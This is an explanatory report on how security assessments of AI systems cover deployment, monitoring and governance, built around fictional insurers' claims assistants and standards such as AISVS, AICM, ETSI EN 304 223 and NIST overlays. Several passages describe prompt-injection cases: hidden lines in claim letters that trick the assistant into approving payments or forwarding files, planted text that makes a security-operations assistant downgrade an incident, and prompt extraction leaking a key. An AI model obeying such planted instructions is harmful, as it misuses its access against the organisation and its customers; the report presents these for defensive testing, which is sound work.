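# How security assessments of AI systems cover deployment, monitoring and governance

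## What a security assessment of an AI system examines

A security assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system and the organisation running it against criteria from laws, standards, contracts or the organisation's own policies. Assessors use these criteria to judge controls, which are technical or organisational measures meant to reduce a risk, such as a limit on who can log in or a weekly review of the logs. When a control falls short of its criterion, the assessor reports a finding with the evidence for it.

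Security assessments covered more than software long before the current generation of AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the vocabulary that assessors use, defines *security assessment* to include management and operational controls as well as technical ones. The assessor must determine how far the controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. This definition dates back at least to a 2015 glossary for US national security systems. Work on AI has often been narrower. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the software, users and organisation around it.

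### The model and the system

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a mathematical structure that uses learned parameters to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, regulations such as the Act try to give model providers and system providers separate obligations. Agents, which take actions through tools as well as producing text, usually count as systems. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface.

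An imaginary insurer runs a claims assistant on a language model rented from a supplier. The insurer's developers have written a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, and have connected the model to a database of policy terms and claim files. The assistant also has tools for emailing customers and releasing payments. All of this runs on cloud servers with accounts, passwords and logs. Customers send in letters and photographs, and claims handlers must approve any payment above £1,000. The supplier may have tested the model thoroughly, but those tests don't cover the insurer's prompt, database, tools, servers or the people who use the system.

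An attacker can exploit this arrangement without breaking into anything. For example, a customer could hide a line in a claim letter telling the assistant to treat the claim as already approved. If the assistant follows this instruction, it makes the payment through the proper tool, using its own valid credentials. This is prompt injection, where text in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The assistant has become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider has tricked into misusing its legitimate powers.

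Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a similar case involving an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no analyst sees it. The attacker has not taken over a server or obtained a password, but the system has failed at its job. The paper proposes counting this as a successful penetration, but not an ordinary mistake by the model. To count, the attacker must have a feasible route, the attacker's capabilities must be stated explicitly, the AI's behaviour must be observable, and the attack must breach an objective that the system exists to serve.

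### Five kinds of check

Organisations buy several different services under the general name of security testing or assurance.

| Kind | Question | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Can skilled attackers get past this system's defences, within agreed limits? | A report of the attacks that worked, how to repeat them and how to stop them |
| Red-team exercise | Could attackers disrupt the organisation's business, and how well would it defend itself? | An account of the simulated attack and of the defenders' response |
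| Control assessment | Are the required controls in place, and do they have the intended effect? | A report on the controls, followed by a plan for fixing the deficiencies |
| Audit | Does the evidence support a conclusion on which other people can rely? | A formal opinion or an audit report |
| Certification | Does the organisation or product conform to a published standard? | A certificate with a stated scope |

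NIST defines *penetration testing* as testing in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. NIST's control on the subject, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, lists time, resources and skills among those constraints. If a test finds no way in, it therefore shows only that these testers did not succeed within their constraints. A successful attack is stronger evidence. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a list of vulnerabilities identifies possible weaknesses, whereas a penetration test attempts to show that an attacker can use one to some effect. AI complicates the reporting because the same hostile input might work on three attempts out of twenty. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the report to give the success rate, or the conditions under which others can reproduce the attack.

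"Red teaming" has two meanings, and a client can easily order one and receive the other. NIST's *red team exercise* is a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. It assesses the organisation as well as its systems, so attackers may telephone staff or look over their shoulders, according to the control text that ATO Pathways reproduces. AI developers mostly mean testing an AI system for flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that defined AI red teaming as structured testing of this kind, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. The definition counts harmful or discriminatory output as a flaw, and it doesn't require testing whether the organisation would detect an attack.

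Majumdar and colleagues want to widen AI red teaming again, so that it covers every stage from the first idea for a system to its retirement and includes legal, policy and management staff. Red teaming would then include much of what a control assessor already does, and the term would be even less informative to a buyer than it is now. A buyer is probably safer writing the questions into the contract.

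A control assessment is the most methodical of the five. NIST expects the assessors to prepare a plan, get it approved, carry it out and write a report. The organisation then fixes deficiencies, updates its security documents and draws up a "plan of action and milestones" for the deficiencies that remain. NIST intends its procedures for both self-assessments and independent assessments, so the assessors can come from inside the organisation.

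Auditors test controls in much the same way, but for different readers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 2201*, which governs audits of controls over financial reporting, the auditor gives an opinion on those controls as a whole and need not gather enough evidence for an opinion on each one. If anyone restricts the scope of the work, the auditor must disclaim an opinion or withdraw, whereas penetration testers routinely accept restrictions. Government performance audits commonly end in findings and recommendations rather than an opinion.

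Certification gives the least detail about an assessment. A customer who sees the insurer's certificate learns that a certifying body judged a stated part of the organisation to meet a standard. The customer usually does not see the evidence, and the certificate may not cover the claims assistant.

### Examine, interview, test

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is the US government's guide to assessing security and privacy controls. It gives assessors three "assessment methods" for obtaining evidence. They can apply these to mechanisms, activities, individuals, or documents such as specifications, all of which NIST calls "assessment objects".

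NIST uses *examine* to cover checking, inspecting, reviewing, observing and analysing. At the insurer, an assessor might read the record that approved the claims assistant, look at the settings of its payment tool and watch a handler deal with a morning's claims. NIST defines *interview* as holding discussions with individuals or groups to understand something, clarify it or locate evidence. The assessor asks a handler what happens when the assistant proposes a payment of £1,400. NIST defines *test* as exercising the object under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with its expected behaviour. The assessor submits a dummy claim for £1,400 and sees whether the payment waits for approval.

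Asking a claims handler whether a control works produces weaker evidence than testing it with a dummy claim. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) ranks four procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control afresh. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The PCAOB wrote this for financial reporting, and most of it applies to AI, but re-performing a control once provides less evidence when the control includes a model, because the model may answer differently the next time. A few trials may be enough for a block in the payment software, which should work on every attempt, but an instruction in the prompt telling the model to refuse large payments needs many trials with varied wording.

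The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If an AI system's prompt forbids a type of payment, a single such payment is enough to show that the instruction can fail, but some doubt about whether it works would remain even after a hundred refusals.

### Design and operating effectiveness

A well-designed control can still fail in practice, so auditors assess its design separately from its operation. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (FISCAM, June 2026), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, distinguishes between design, implementation and operating effectiveness. To assess design, auditors consider whether the control, alone or with others, can achieve its objective and address the risk. To assess implementation, they consider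 whether the control exists and has been put into operation. To assess operating effectiveness, they consider, among other things, whether the control was applied at the relevant times during the audit period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means.

The insurer's approval rule shows the difference. Payments above £1,000 wait in a queue until a claims handler releases them. The handler can see the whole file, has the authority to refuse and has been trained on false claims. The rule would stop most bad payments if people followed it, so the design passes. The queue exists and the dummy claim stops there, so the control is in place. The assessor then draws 40 payments from the past six months and checks who released each one. Handlers released 29. The other 11 went out in August under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, because a developer had set up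 a script to clear a backlog during the holidays. Nobody read those 11 claims, so the control fails on operating effectiveness.

The dummy claim could not have revealed this, because it tested the queue on only one day in the autumn. PCAOB says that testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence than testing it over a shorter one. It also says that a control can be effective despite some deviations. The control might pass with one late approval out of 40, but it would fail if software had approved the assistant's payments for a month.

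### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the insurer had hired penetration testers for two weeks before it launched the assistant. They sent 300 claim letters with hidden instructions, tried to read other customers' files and attacked the login page. None of the attacks worked, and their report listed no findings. The test was useful because reading security policies would not have shown how the assistant handles a hostile letter.

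The following week the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The insurer has changed nothing, but the 300 letters failed against a model it no longer uses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) concludes that such testing has to run in cycles, especially when the application's structure is revised. *Test and verify security*, guidance from the New South Wales government's Digital NSW, calls for penetration tests before and after a service goes live and after any significant change. It adds that a technology can become insecure without changing, once someone publishes a new vulnerability. The insurer can follow this sound advice only if someone there learns that the model has changed. That depends on the supply contract and the insurer's change procedure, and the testers examined neither.

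The 300 letters arrived within a fortnight, and nobody at the insurer rang to ask about them. The monitoring may not have been running yet. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research institute RAND, includes a table of controls by phase in which runtime monitoring starts only at deployment, so a test before launch may come too early to exercise it. Or the logs may have recorded every letter without anyone having the job of reading them. The testers' report would look the same either way, since their task was to find out whether the attacks worked.

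A governance gap is a finding that ownership, policy, inventory, a risk decision or oversight is missing or ineffective, as opposed to a flaw in the software. For example, an insurer's AI assistant sends payments under £1,000 without a human check. Someone should have decided that the insurer could bear the losses from the assistant's mistakes, but when the assessor asks who did, the product manager names the compliance department and the compliance department names IT. A penetration test would find this gap only by luck, because the insurer designed the assistant to work this way and the tester has no check to defeat.

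### Technical standards and management standards

The main standards are divided in the same way. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, lists 191 security requirements for AI systems in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. An assessor should be able to verify each one. OWASP says on the standard's page that it is not a governance framework and does not set out how to assess risk. For governance, OWASP refers readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, guides on complying with the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to its preface, the AISVS also excludes general application security, so the insurer's login page needs a different OWASP standard. OWASP's companion *AI Testing Guide* has testing chapters on the application, the model, the infrastructure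 and the data, but none on the organisation.

Management standards have the opposite limit, because an auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the insurer has policies, assigned roles and regular reviews, but does not test the assistant by sending it hostile letters. LRQA warns that governance documentation alone does not prove that AI controls work. LRQA has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells assurance services, but the August payments support the warning, because the approval rule was on file throughout.

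The line between technical and organisational requirements is less clear than OWASP's disclaimer suggests, since AISVS has chapters on change control and monitoring, which are partly organisational matters. Even so, an insurer could satisfy both kinds of standard and still have a problem that neither assessor would report. For example, AISVS requires that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself rotate on a defined schedule. Suppose the claims assistant's settings change its credentials once a year, but the insurer's policy requires a change every 90 days. The technical tester passes the system because it has a defined schedule that works, and the management auditor passes the policy because it is properly approved and has a named owner. To catch the discrepancy, one of them has to compare the policy with the settings.

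## Choosing the scope, the criteria and the sample

Before gathering evidence, the assessor and the client agree on what the assessment will cover, which criteria to use and how many records to examine. A poor choice on any of these can cause the assessor to miss a problem.

A second invented insurer works in euros and gives its claims assistant less freedom to pay than the first one did. Customers write to the assistant through the insurer's website, and it handles 12,000 conversations a month. The insurer built the application, but another company owns the language model. The application sends requests to that company and receives the model's replies through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The assistant has four tools, which let it read a claim, search the insurer's policies, send an email and pay a customer up to €500. Larger payments go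 to a claims handler.

### Drawing the boundary

The assessor can find the boundary by following one claim from the customer's first message to the payment. The message passes through the website to the application, which adds the prompt and sends both to the model provider. The model's reply may call a tool, which may read the claims database, send mail through the insurer's mail server or instruct the payment service. The application logs the process. Claims handlers take over the larger payments, and a small team edits the prompt. All of this belongs in the scope, including the people, because any of it can change what the customer receives.

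A client is most likely to leave out the payment service, which the finance department runs and which is much older than the assistant. But the insurer may enforce the €500 limit there, and that limit is its main protection if someone manipulates the model. Even with the limit, the assistant could pay out €6 million a month if every conversation ended in one maximum payment. The assessor could sensibly include the limit and the connection to the assistant, leave out the rest of the finance system and record the reason.

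The scope also needs dates and versions. "The claims assistant, April to September" describes two different systems if the provider replaced the model in July. An assessor who records the model and prompt versions can later tell which system a test result applies to.

### Dividing the controls among three companies

The insurer depends on two suppliers. The model provider runs the model behind the API, and a cloud company, the host, runs the servers that hold the insurer's application, database and logs. The controls might divide as follows, although the actual division depends on the contracts.

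| Control | Model provider | Host | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the training data and the model | Does the work | No part | Asks for evidence |
| Changing the model version | Gives notice and keeps the old version available for a time | No part | Tests the new version before switching |
| Securing servers and networks | Secures the servers that run the model | Secures the buildings, machines and network | Configures its own accounts and firewalls |
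| Managing access keys | Issues and revokes keys to the model | Supplies a secure store for keys | Decides who and what may use each key |
| Limiting the prompt and tools | No part | No part | Does all the work |
| Logging | Keeps a record of API requests | Stores the insurer's logs | Decides what to log and reads it |

Problems often arise where two companies share a control. The host may offer a secure store for keys while the insurer's developers keep the key in a text file, and each company may believe the other has protected it.

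The assessor usually has no right to inspect the suppliers, but can check what the insurer did to assess them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires a company to carry out a due diligence assessment of any external provider it works with and to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. The insurer therefore can't rely on the provider's brochure alone to answer the assessor's questions about the model.

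A provider's audit report is better evidence if the audit covered the relevant systems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should confirm that earlier outside audits included the training environments, the data pipelines and the infrastructure that runs the model. A report on the provider's office network would provide little evidence about the claims assistant.

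The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published separate auditing guidelines for different roles, and the insurer has two of these roles. It is an "AI customer" because it buys the use of a model, and an "application provider" because it builds a product on that model. The choice of guidelines greatly affects what an auditor examines. For example, one of the Alliance's controls requires security boundaries for agents. For this control, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) directs the auditor to the acceptable-use policy, staff training, the approval of agent tools and the monitoring of their use. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) directs the auditor to the agent's formally defined and approved roles, actions and API access. An assessor who treated the insurer only as a customer could review training records without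 checking who approved the payment tool.

### Criteria ready for use

Three of the main published sets of AI security criteria are complete enough to use in an assessment. They differ in how precisely they specify what the assessor should test.

AISVS 1.0, OWASP's technical standard, is the most directly testable. It has 12 chapters of requirements, from training data to monitoring, and a companion wiki lists suggested audit steps, tools and evidence for each requirement. Chapter 9, on agents, matters most for an assistant that can pay people. According to LRQA, it covers human approval for high-impact actions, limits on how long an agent may run, isolation of the agent's tools and a way to shut the agent down.

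AISVS assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 holds the basic controls for every AI system, Level 2 adds controls for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for systems that must withstand sophisticated attacks. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The insurer's assistant fits two levels, because OWASP's guidance assigns customer-facing systems and personal data to Level 2 but regulated industries to Level 3. Insurance is regulated, but an assistant with a €500 limit is hardly critical infrastructure. The insurer could reasonably apply Level 3 to the agent chapter and Level 2 to the rest. It should decide before testing starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a level that the assistant has already passed.

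The assessor should also record which version of the standard was used. As late as June 2026, a conference talk abstract listed by OWASP (2026) described the standard as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, and version 1.01 is already in progress. OWASP recommends including the version when citing a requirement because the numbering may change. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is the rule on rotating agents' credentials.

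The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) covers much more of the organisation. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including staffing, physical security and business continuity. The package also contains a 320-question questionnaire, implementation advice and auditing guidelines for each role. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) considers these materials at least as important as the extra controls. For an assessor they probably matter more, because a control objective such as "establish security boundaries for agents" is too broad to test until someone has specified what evidence would satisfy it.

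The AICM also comes with mappings to other frameworks, which are easy to misread. The EU AI Act mapping compares each of the Alliance's 247 controls with the Act, so a full gap means that the matrix contains something the Act lacks. Bregkou reports "no gap" for 50 controls, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. These figures don't measure how much of the Act the matrix covers. An insurer that wants to know which of its legal duties the matrix leaves out has to start from the Act and check each duty against the controls.

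ETSI, one of the three standards bodies the European Union officially recognises, published EN 304 223 in December 2025. Its 13 principles and 72 provisions cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects organisations to use it as a common baseline in supplier requirements and procurement. That would suit the insurer, which could write the provisions into its next contract with the model provider.

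EN 304 223 divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians. The insurer is all three, because it created the system, runs it and controls the claim files. The assessor must also distinguish requirements, which ETSI marks with "shall", from recommendations, which it marks with "should", sometimes in the same sentence. The insurer "shall" carry out due diligence on its model provider, but it only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. Missing due diligence is therefore a finding, while a provider that ignores the standard might justify no more than an observation.

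Even if it met EN 304 223, the insurer would still have to check its duties under the EU AI Act separately, because EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists "None" under directives or regulations in its entry for the standard. The standard also does not cover the host's work in depth. For that work, ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification on the computing platforms that run AI models.

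### NIST's drafts and the ordinary controls beneath them

NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. The first applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) groups its guidance under the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the guidance on securing AI systems directly concerns the claims assistant.

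A security department that already reports against the Cybersecurity Framework could use the Profile to add the assistant to its existing reports. The Profile also gives governance and recovery as much prominence as protection. But the framework describes outcomes, so the assessor would still have to work out what to test. The Profile is also a preliminary draft from December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and after three working sessions in April and May, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

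"SI" stands for Super Intelligence. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", whatever the system's abilities. On 20 October, NIST renamed its second project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so an assessor will see both names for the same work.

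An overlay adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system. Overlays could eventually suit the insurer well, because they give specific controls and explain how to apply them. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five use cases, two of which closely fit the claims assistant: assistants built on language models, and single agents. On 2 December 2026, however, the page still offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as forecasting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. In it, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first two drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

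NIST's outline assumes that the organisation has already put in place its moderate baseline, a ready-made selection of ordinary security controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The overlay therefore lists only the additional controls needed for AI, and it may include a refinement of a control without the control itself. For example, the draft list contains a measure to stop data leaking out across a network boundary, but not the basic control on protecting that boundary, because the baseline already includes it.

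An organisation could therefore meet every control in such an overlay while former employees could still log in. NIST knows the assumption is strong and asked reviewers to suggest alternatives. Other AI criteria rely on similar assumptions. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no counterpart to 104 of the Alliance's 247 controls, and Bregkou attributes 97 of those gaps to ordinary matters that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general security standards.

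At the insurer, the assessor should ask for recent evidence that someone has checked the ordinary controls, such as an audit against a general security standard, and confirm that the check covered the assistant's servers. Without that evidence, the assessor has to test some of those controls directly, starting with accounts, backups and software updates. If the budget doesn't allow this, the report should state prominently that it assumes the controls work.

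### Combining the criteria

For the claims assistant, AISVS 1.0 is a good basis for the technical tests, and the Alliance's guidelines for application providers can supply the organisational checks. The criteria should also include the insurer's own policies, since they may be stricter than either. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, would add little unless the insurer wants the certificate. The NIST drafts are useful for ideas, but if the assessor reported a finding against one, the insurer could fairly reply that nobody had asked it to comply with a draft.

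Using all 191 AISVS requirements and all 247 AICM controls would produce a list of 438 items with a lot of duplication. The assessor can filter the list by role, dropping items that only a model provider could meet, and then test overlapping requirements together. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* helps identify the overlaps because it links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. One test of whether a hostile claim letter can trigger a payment may then serve as evidence under several frameworks.

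### Choosing who assesses

The insurer can ask the team that runs the assistant, its own internal auditors or an outside firm to do the assessment. The team knows the system best and can start right away. The Alliance's questionnaire suits this kind of self-assessment, and a company can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry as Level 1 of a scheme called STAR for AI. But the people who chose the settings are judging their own choices, and they will tend to miss the same problems they missed the first time. Self-assessment is most valuable as preparation for a review by someone else, because the team then has a reason to find problems first.

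Internal auditors work for the insurer but not for the team that runs the assistant. They can obtain records without negotiating a contract, and can return in three months to see whether a control still works. Whether they count as independent depends on who can overrule them. The Cloud Security Alliance wants an independent assessment at least once a year, overseen by a board committee or a similar body, so that the people who manage the AI systems cannot influence or control it. Internal auditors could meet that condition if they report to the board, but not if they report to the executive who launched the assistant.

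An outside assessor brings skills that few insurers have in-house, such as writing prompt injections, and its findings carry more weight with customers and regulators. Level 2 of the STAR scheme requires a third-party audit for this reason. ETSI recommends using independent security testers whose technical skills are relevant to the AI system, which rules out a firm that has only tested websites. But the insurer pays the outside firm and decides what it may see. A firm without access to the payment ledger may learn less in two weeks than an internal auditor could in an afternoon. Access is also a problem for outside assessors at AI laboratories.

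A mix of assessors would probably serve the insurer best. The product team could answer the questionnaire, internal auditors could check the answers against records, and an outside firm could attack the assistant and its tools. Hiring outsiders for everything would cost more and waste much of their time finding out who works where.

### Working out how many records to check

Some controls produce thousands of records, and the assessor can read only a few. Suppose the insurer requires the assistant to confirm a customer's identity before it discusses a claim. The assistant handles 12,000 conversations a month, so the assessor must choose which transcripts to read to check that it does this.

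The assessor needs a complete list before drawing a sample. For model development, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines tell auditors to obtain an inventory of the models, compare it with logs and other records to check that it is complete, and only then select a representative sample. The same order makes sense for conversations and payments. If the assessor samples payments from the assistant's own log, any payment that the assistant failed to log cannot be selected. Comparing the log with the bank ledger would reveal the missing payment.

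Suppose that the assessor draws 25 conversations at random and finds that the assistant confirmed the customer's identity in all of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, each conversation has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and 25 in a row have a probability of (1 − *p*)^25. The assessor then looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

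If a sample of 25 has no failures, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 1,350 conversations a month in which the assistant discussed a claim with someone whose identity it had not confirmed. The same formula gives the limits for larger samples.

| Random records checked, all clean | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95% confidence | Equivalent conversations a month |
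|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 1,350 |
| 59 | 5.0% | About 600 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 120 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 11.3%, an assessor using this method would see a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be zero, and the result doesn't mean that 11% of conversations fail. But the insurer cannot use 25 clean records to argue that fewer than one in a hundred conversations fail.

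The right number of transcripts to read depends on how much harm a failure would do. At five minutes each, reading 299 takes about 25 hours, which is reasonable for a control that protects customers' medical details and excessive for one that checks the greeting. The insurer could also have a language model read all 12,000 transcripts. The assessor would then read a random sample of those the model had passed, to estimate how many failures it had missed.

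One failure in a sample of 25 records is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 17.6%. An assessor who wants to tolerate one failure and still keep that upper limit at 5% needs 93 records from the start. Adding records after a bad result and stopping once the total looks acceptable makes the stated confidence wrong.

The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. Suppose instead that the insurer changed the assistant's prompt 40 times in a year, and the assessor checks 25 of those changes at random and finds that each was approved. If three of the 40 had lacked approval, the sample would have missed all three only 4.6% of the time. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most two changes lacked approval, a much stronger conclusion than a sample of 25 from 12,000 records could support.

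Random samples also often miss a control that fails completely for a short time. If the identity check stopped working for one week in the year, a random sample of 25 conversations from that year would contain none from that week about 62% of the time. The assessor can reduce this risk by drawing some records from every month and extra ones from the days after each model or prompt change.

A sample with no failures also goes out of date, as the first insurer's penetration test did when the supplier replaced the model. ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a method for continuous, automated assessment. If ordinary software checks identity before the claim reaches the model, the old sample remains useful until someone changes that software.

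### What a judgmental sample can't show

Assessors often use a judgmental sample, which means they choose records that look risky. This is a good way to find failures. At the insurer, the assessor might review every conversation that led to a complaint, every payment of exactly €500 and every payment to a bank account added the same day. If someone has found a way to trick the assistant, these records are more likely to reveal it than 59 chosen at random.

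The formula above works only if the assessor selected the records at random. If the assessor picked 59 payments by hand and all were clean, that result puts no upper limit on the failure rate among the rest. The assessor may have looked for the wrong signs, or claims handlers may already watch payments of €500 and ignore those of €80. A high failure rate in a judgmental sample is equally hard to generalise. If 6 of 20 suspicious payments turn out to be improper, the insurer has six improper payments to deal with, but it can't conclude that 30% of all payments are improper. It also can't treat a rise from two last year to six this year as a trend unless both assessors chose their records by the same rule.

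The assessor can draw both kinds of sample and report them separately. If 25 random records and 34 suspicious ones are all clean, the limit on the failure rate is still 11%, because only the random records count towards the sample size in the table.

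## Checking how the system is deployed and changed

After settling the scope, criteria and sample, the assessor checks the claims assistant that pays up to €500, starting with who let it go live, how the insurer set it up and what has changed since. Four controls in NIST's SP 800-53 apply throughout. AC-6 limits each account to the access it needs, and CM-2 requires an agreed record of how the system should be configured. CM-3 governs how people propose, approve and record changes, and CM-4 requires someone to work out a change's effects before making it.

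AISVS, the OWASP standard, covers the AI-specific side of deployment and change in chapters 3 to 6, on model changes, infrastructure, access and supply chain, and in chapter 9, on agents. OWASP renumbered requirements while writing the standard, so a number from the March 2026 working draft, such as "draft 3.4.1", may refer to a different requirement in version 1.0. Findings should cite the version 1.0 number.

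### The decision to go live

US federal agencies call this decision an authorisation to operate (ATO). A senior official records that the system may run and accepts the remaining risk. An insurer would more likely call it a go-live approval. Committee minutes are enough evidence if they show who accepted the risk, that this person had the authority, and what they knew at the time.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 certification, has proposed contents for such a record in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The record should identify the system, the limits within which it may operate, the evidence and tests, the main findings, the remaining risks, any conditions, the person who decided, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The company wants the record only for deployments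 that the institution itself rates as material or high-risk, which probably include an assistant that can pay out money.

The assessor checks that the decision to authorise the system came before the first real customer conversation in the logs, and that the system described in the record is the one now running. Suppose the insurer's risk committee approved the assistant on 3 March and the first customer wrote to it on 10 March. The approval came first, but the committee's paper describes an assistant that answers questions about claims, and the developers added the payment tool in May. Nobody has authorised the system that customers use today. This is a common way for an authorisation to fail. Another is that a pilot gradually became a service, in which case there may be no record at all.

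The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists new model deployments among the significant changes that should trigger a fresh assessment. Adding a payment tool should surely trigger one too.

### Separating test from production

Developers need to be able to test how the assistant fails without making real payments. OWASP's *C03 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, the working draft of chapter 3, calls for separate development, test and production environments (draft 3.4.1), each with its own data stores and agent tools. The assessor asks which databases, keys and tool addresses each environment uses, and checks whether test and production share any.

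The lists may be out of date, so the assessor, with the insurer's permission, also tries to reach the live systems from the test environment. They try to open a dummy record in the live claims database and to send €1 to an account the insurer controls. The database should deny access, and the payment should go no further than a simulated payment service.

The separation between test and live systems usually fails because they share tools. Copying the application is easy, but building a realistic imitation of a payment service or mail server takes work, so a developer connects the test assistant to the real one. The hostile letters the team uses for testing can then cause the assistant to email real customers.

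The test and production environments should still match in everything that affects the assistant's answers. If the test version searches last year's policy documents or has a stricter filter, its results are weak evidence of how the production version behaves.

### The configuration baseline and the secrets

The agreed record under CM-2 is the baseline. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST notes that ordinary IT baselines may leave out machine learning libraries and model architectures, and it also covers data pipelines and model settings. For the claims assistant, the baseline should include at least the model identifier, the full prompt, the tools and their limits, the filter settings, and the version of the document collection the assistant searches.

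The assessor exports the live settings, compares them with the baseline and asks about every difference. The prompt often has no baseline because the team edits it in a web page that keeps only the latest text. Draft 3.4.2 would put prompt templates and tool definitions under version control, which keeps each earlier version and records who made each change.

Secrets are passwords, access keys and anything else that gives its holder access. OWASP SAMM, a model for judging how well an organisation builds security into its software, advises keeping production secrets away from developers. Designated people can add the secrets at deployment, or the configuration files can store them encrypted. Production secrets should also stay out of test environments.

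The assessor searches the code and its history for keys, because a key deleted from the current file is still in the older versions. The assessor also searches the prompt. If a developer has put a key there so that the model can call a tool, a customer who persuades the assistant to recite its instructions will get the key. If the assessor finds an exposed key, the insurer has to replace it, because deleting the text doesn't remove copies people have already made.

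### What the assistant can reach

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends protecting the boundary between the AI system and the rest of the IT environment and looking for blind spots in those protections. At the insurer, the assessor requests the firewall rules for both inbound and outbound traffic. Inbound rules tend to get most of the attention, while outbound rules often allow everything because the developers had to download software during installation and nobody restricted access afterwards. To test the outbound rules, the assessor tries to connect from the assistant's server to an outside address that the assistant has no reason to use.

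Even a strict firewall wouldn't stop the assistant from emailing a claim file to a stranger, because the assistant has to reach the mail server to do its job. To test for this, the assessor can plant an instruction in a dummy claim letter telling the assistant to forward the file to an outside address. If the message arrives, the insurer needs to limit the email tool itself, for example by having it refuse any recipient other than the address on the claim.

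### Accounts for people, services and agents

NIST's outline applies AC-6, the rule of least privilege, to services and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving each automated component its own identity and limiting service accounts to specific data and computing resources. OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to the working draft, lists a unique cryptographic identity for each agent (draft 9.4.1), so that other systems can verify which agent is calling them.

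Controls are often much looser in practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the lowest maturity level as one where agents log in with shared keys, some roles serve both agents and people, permissions are broad, and nobody can revoke an agent's access. The logs then don't clearly separate the assistant's actions from a claims handler's, so an investigator may not be able to tell which of them made a payment.

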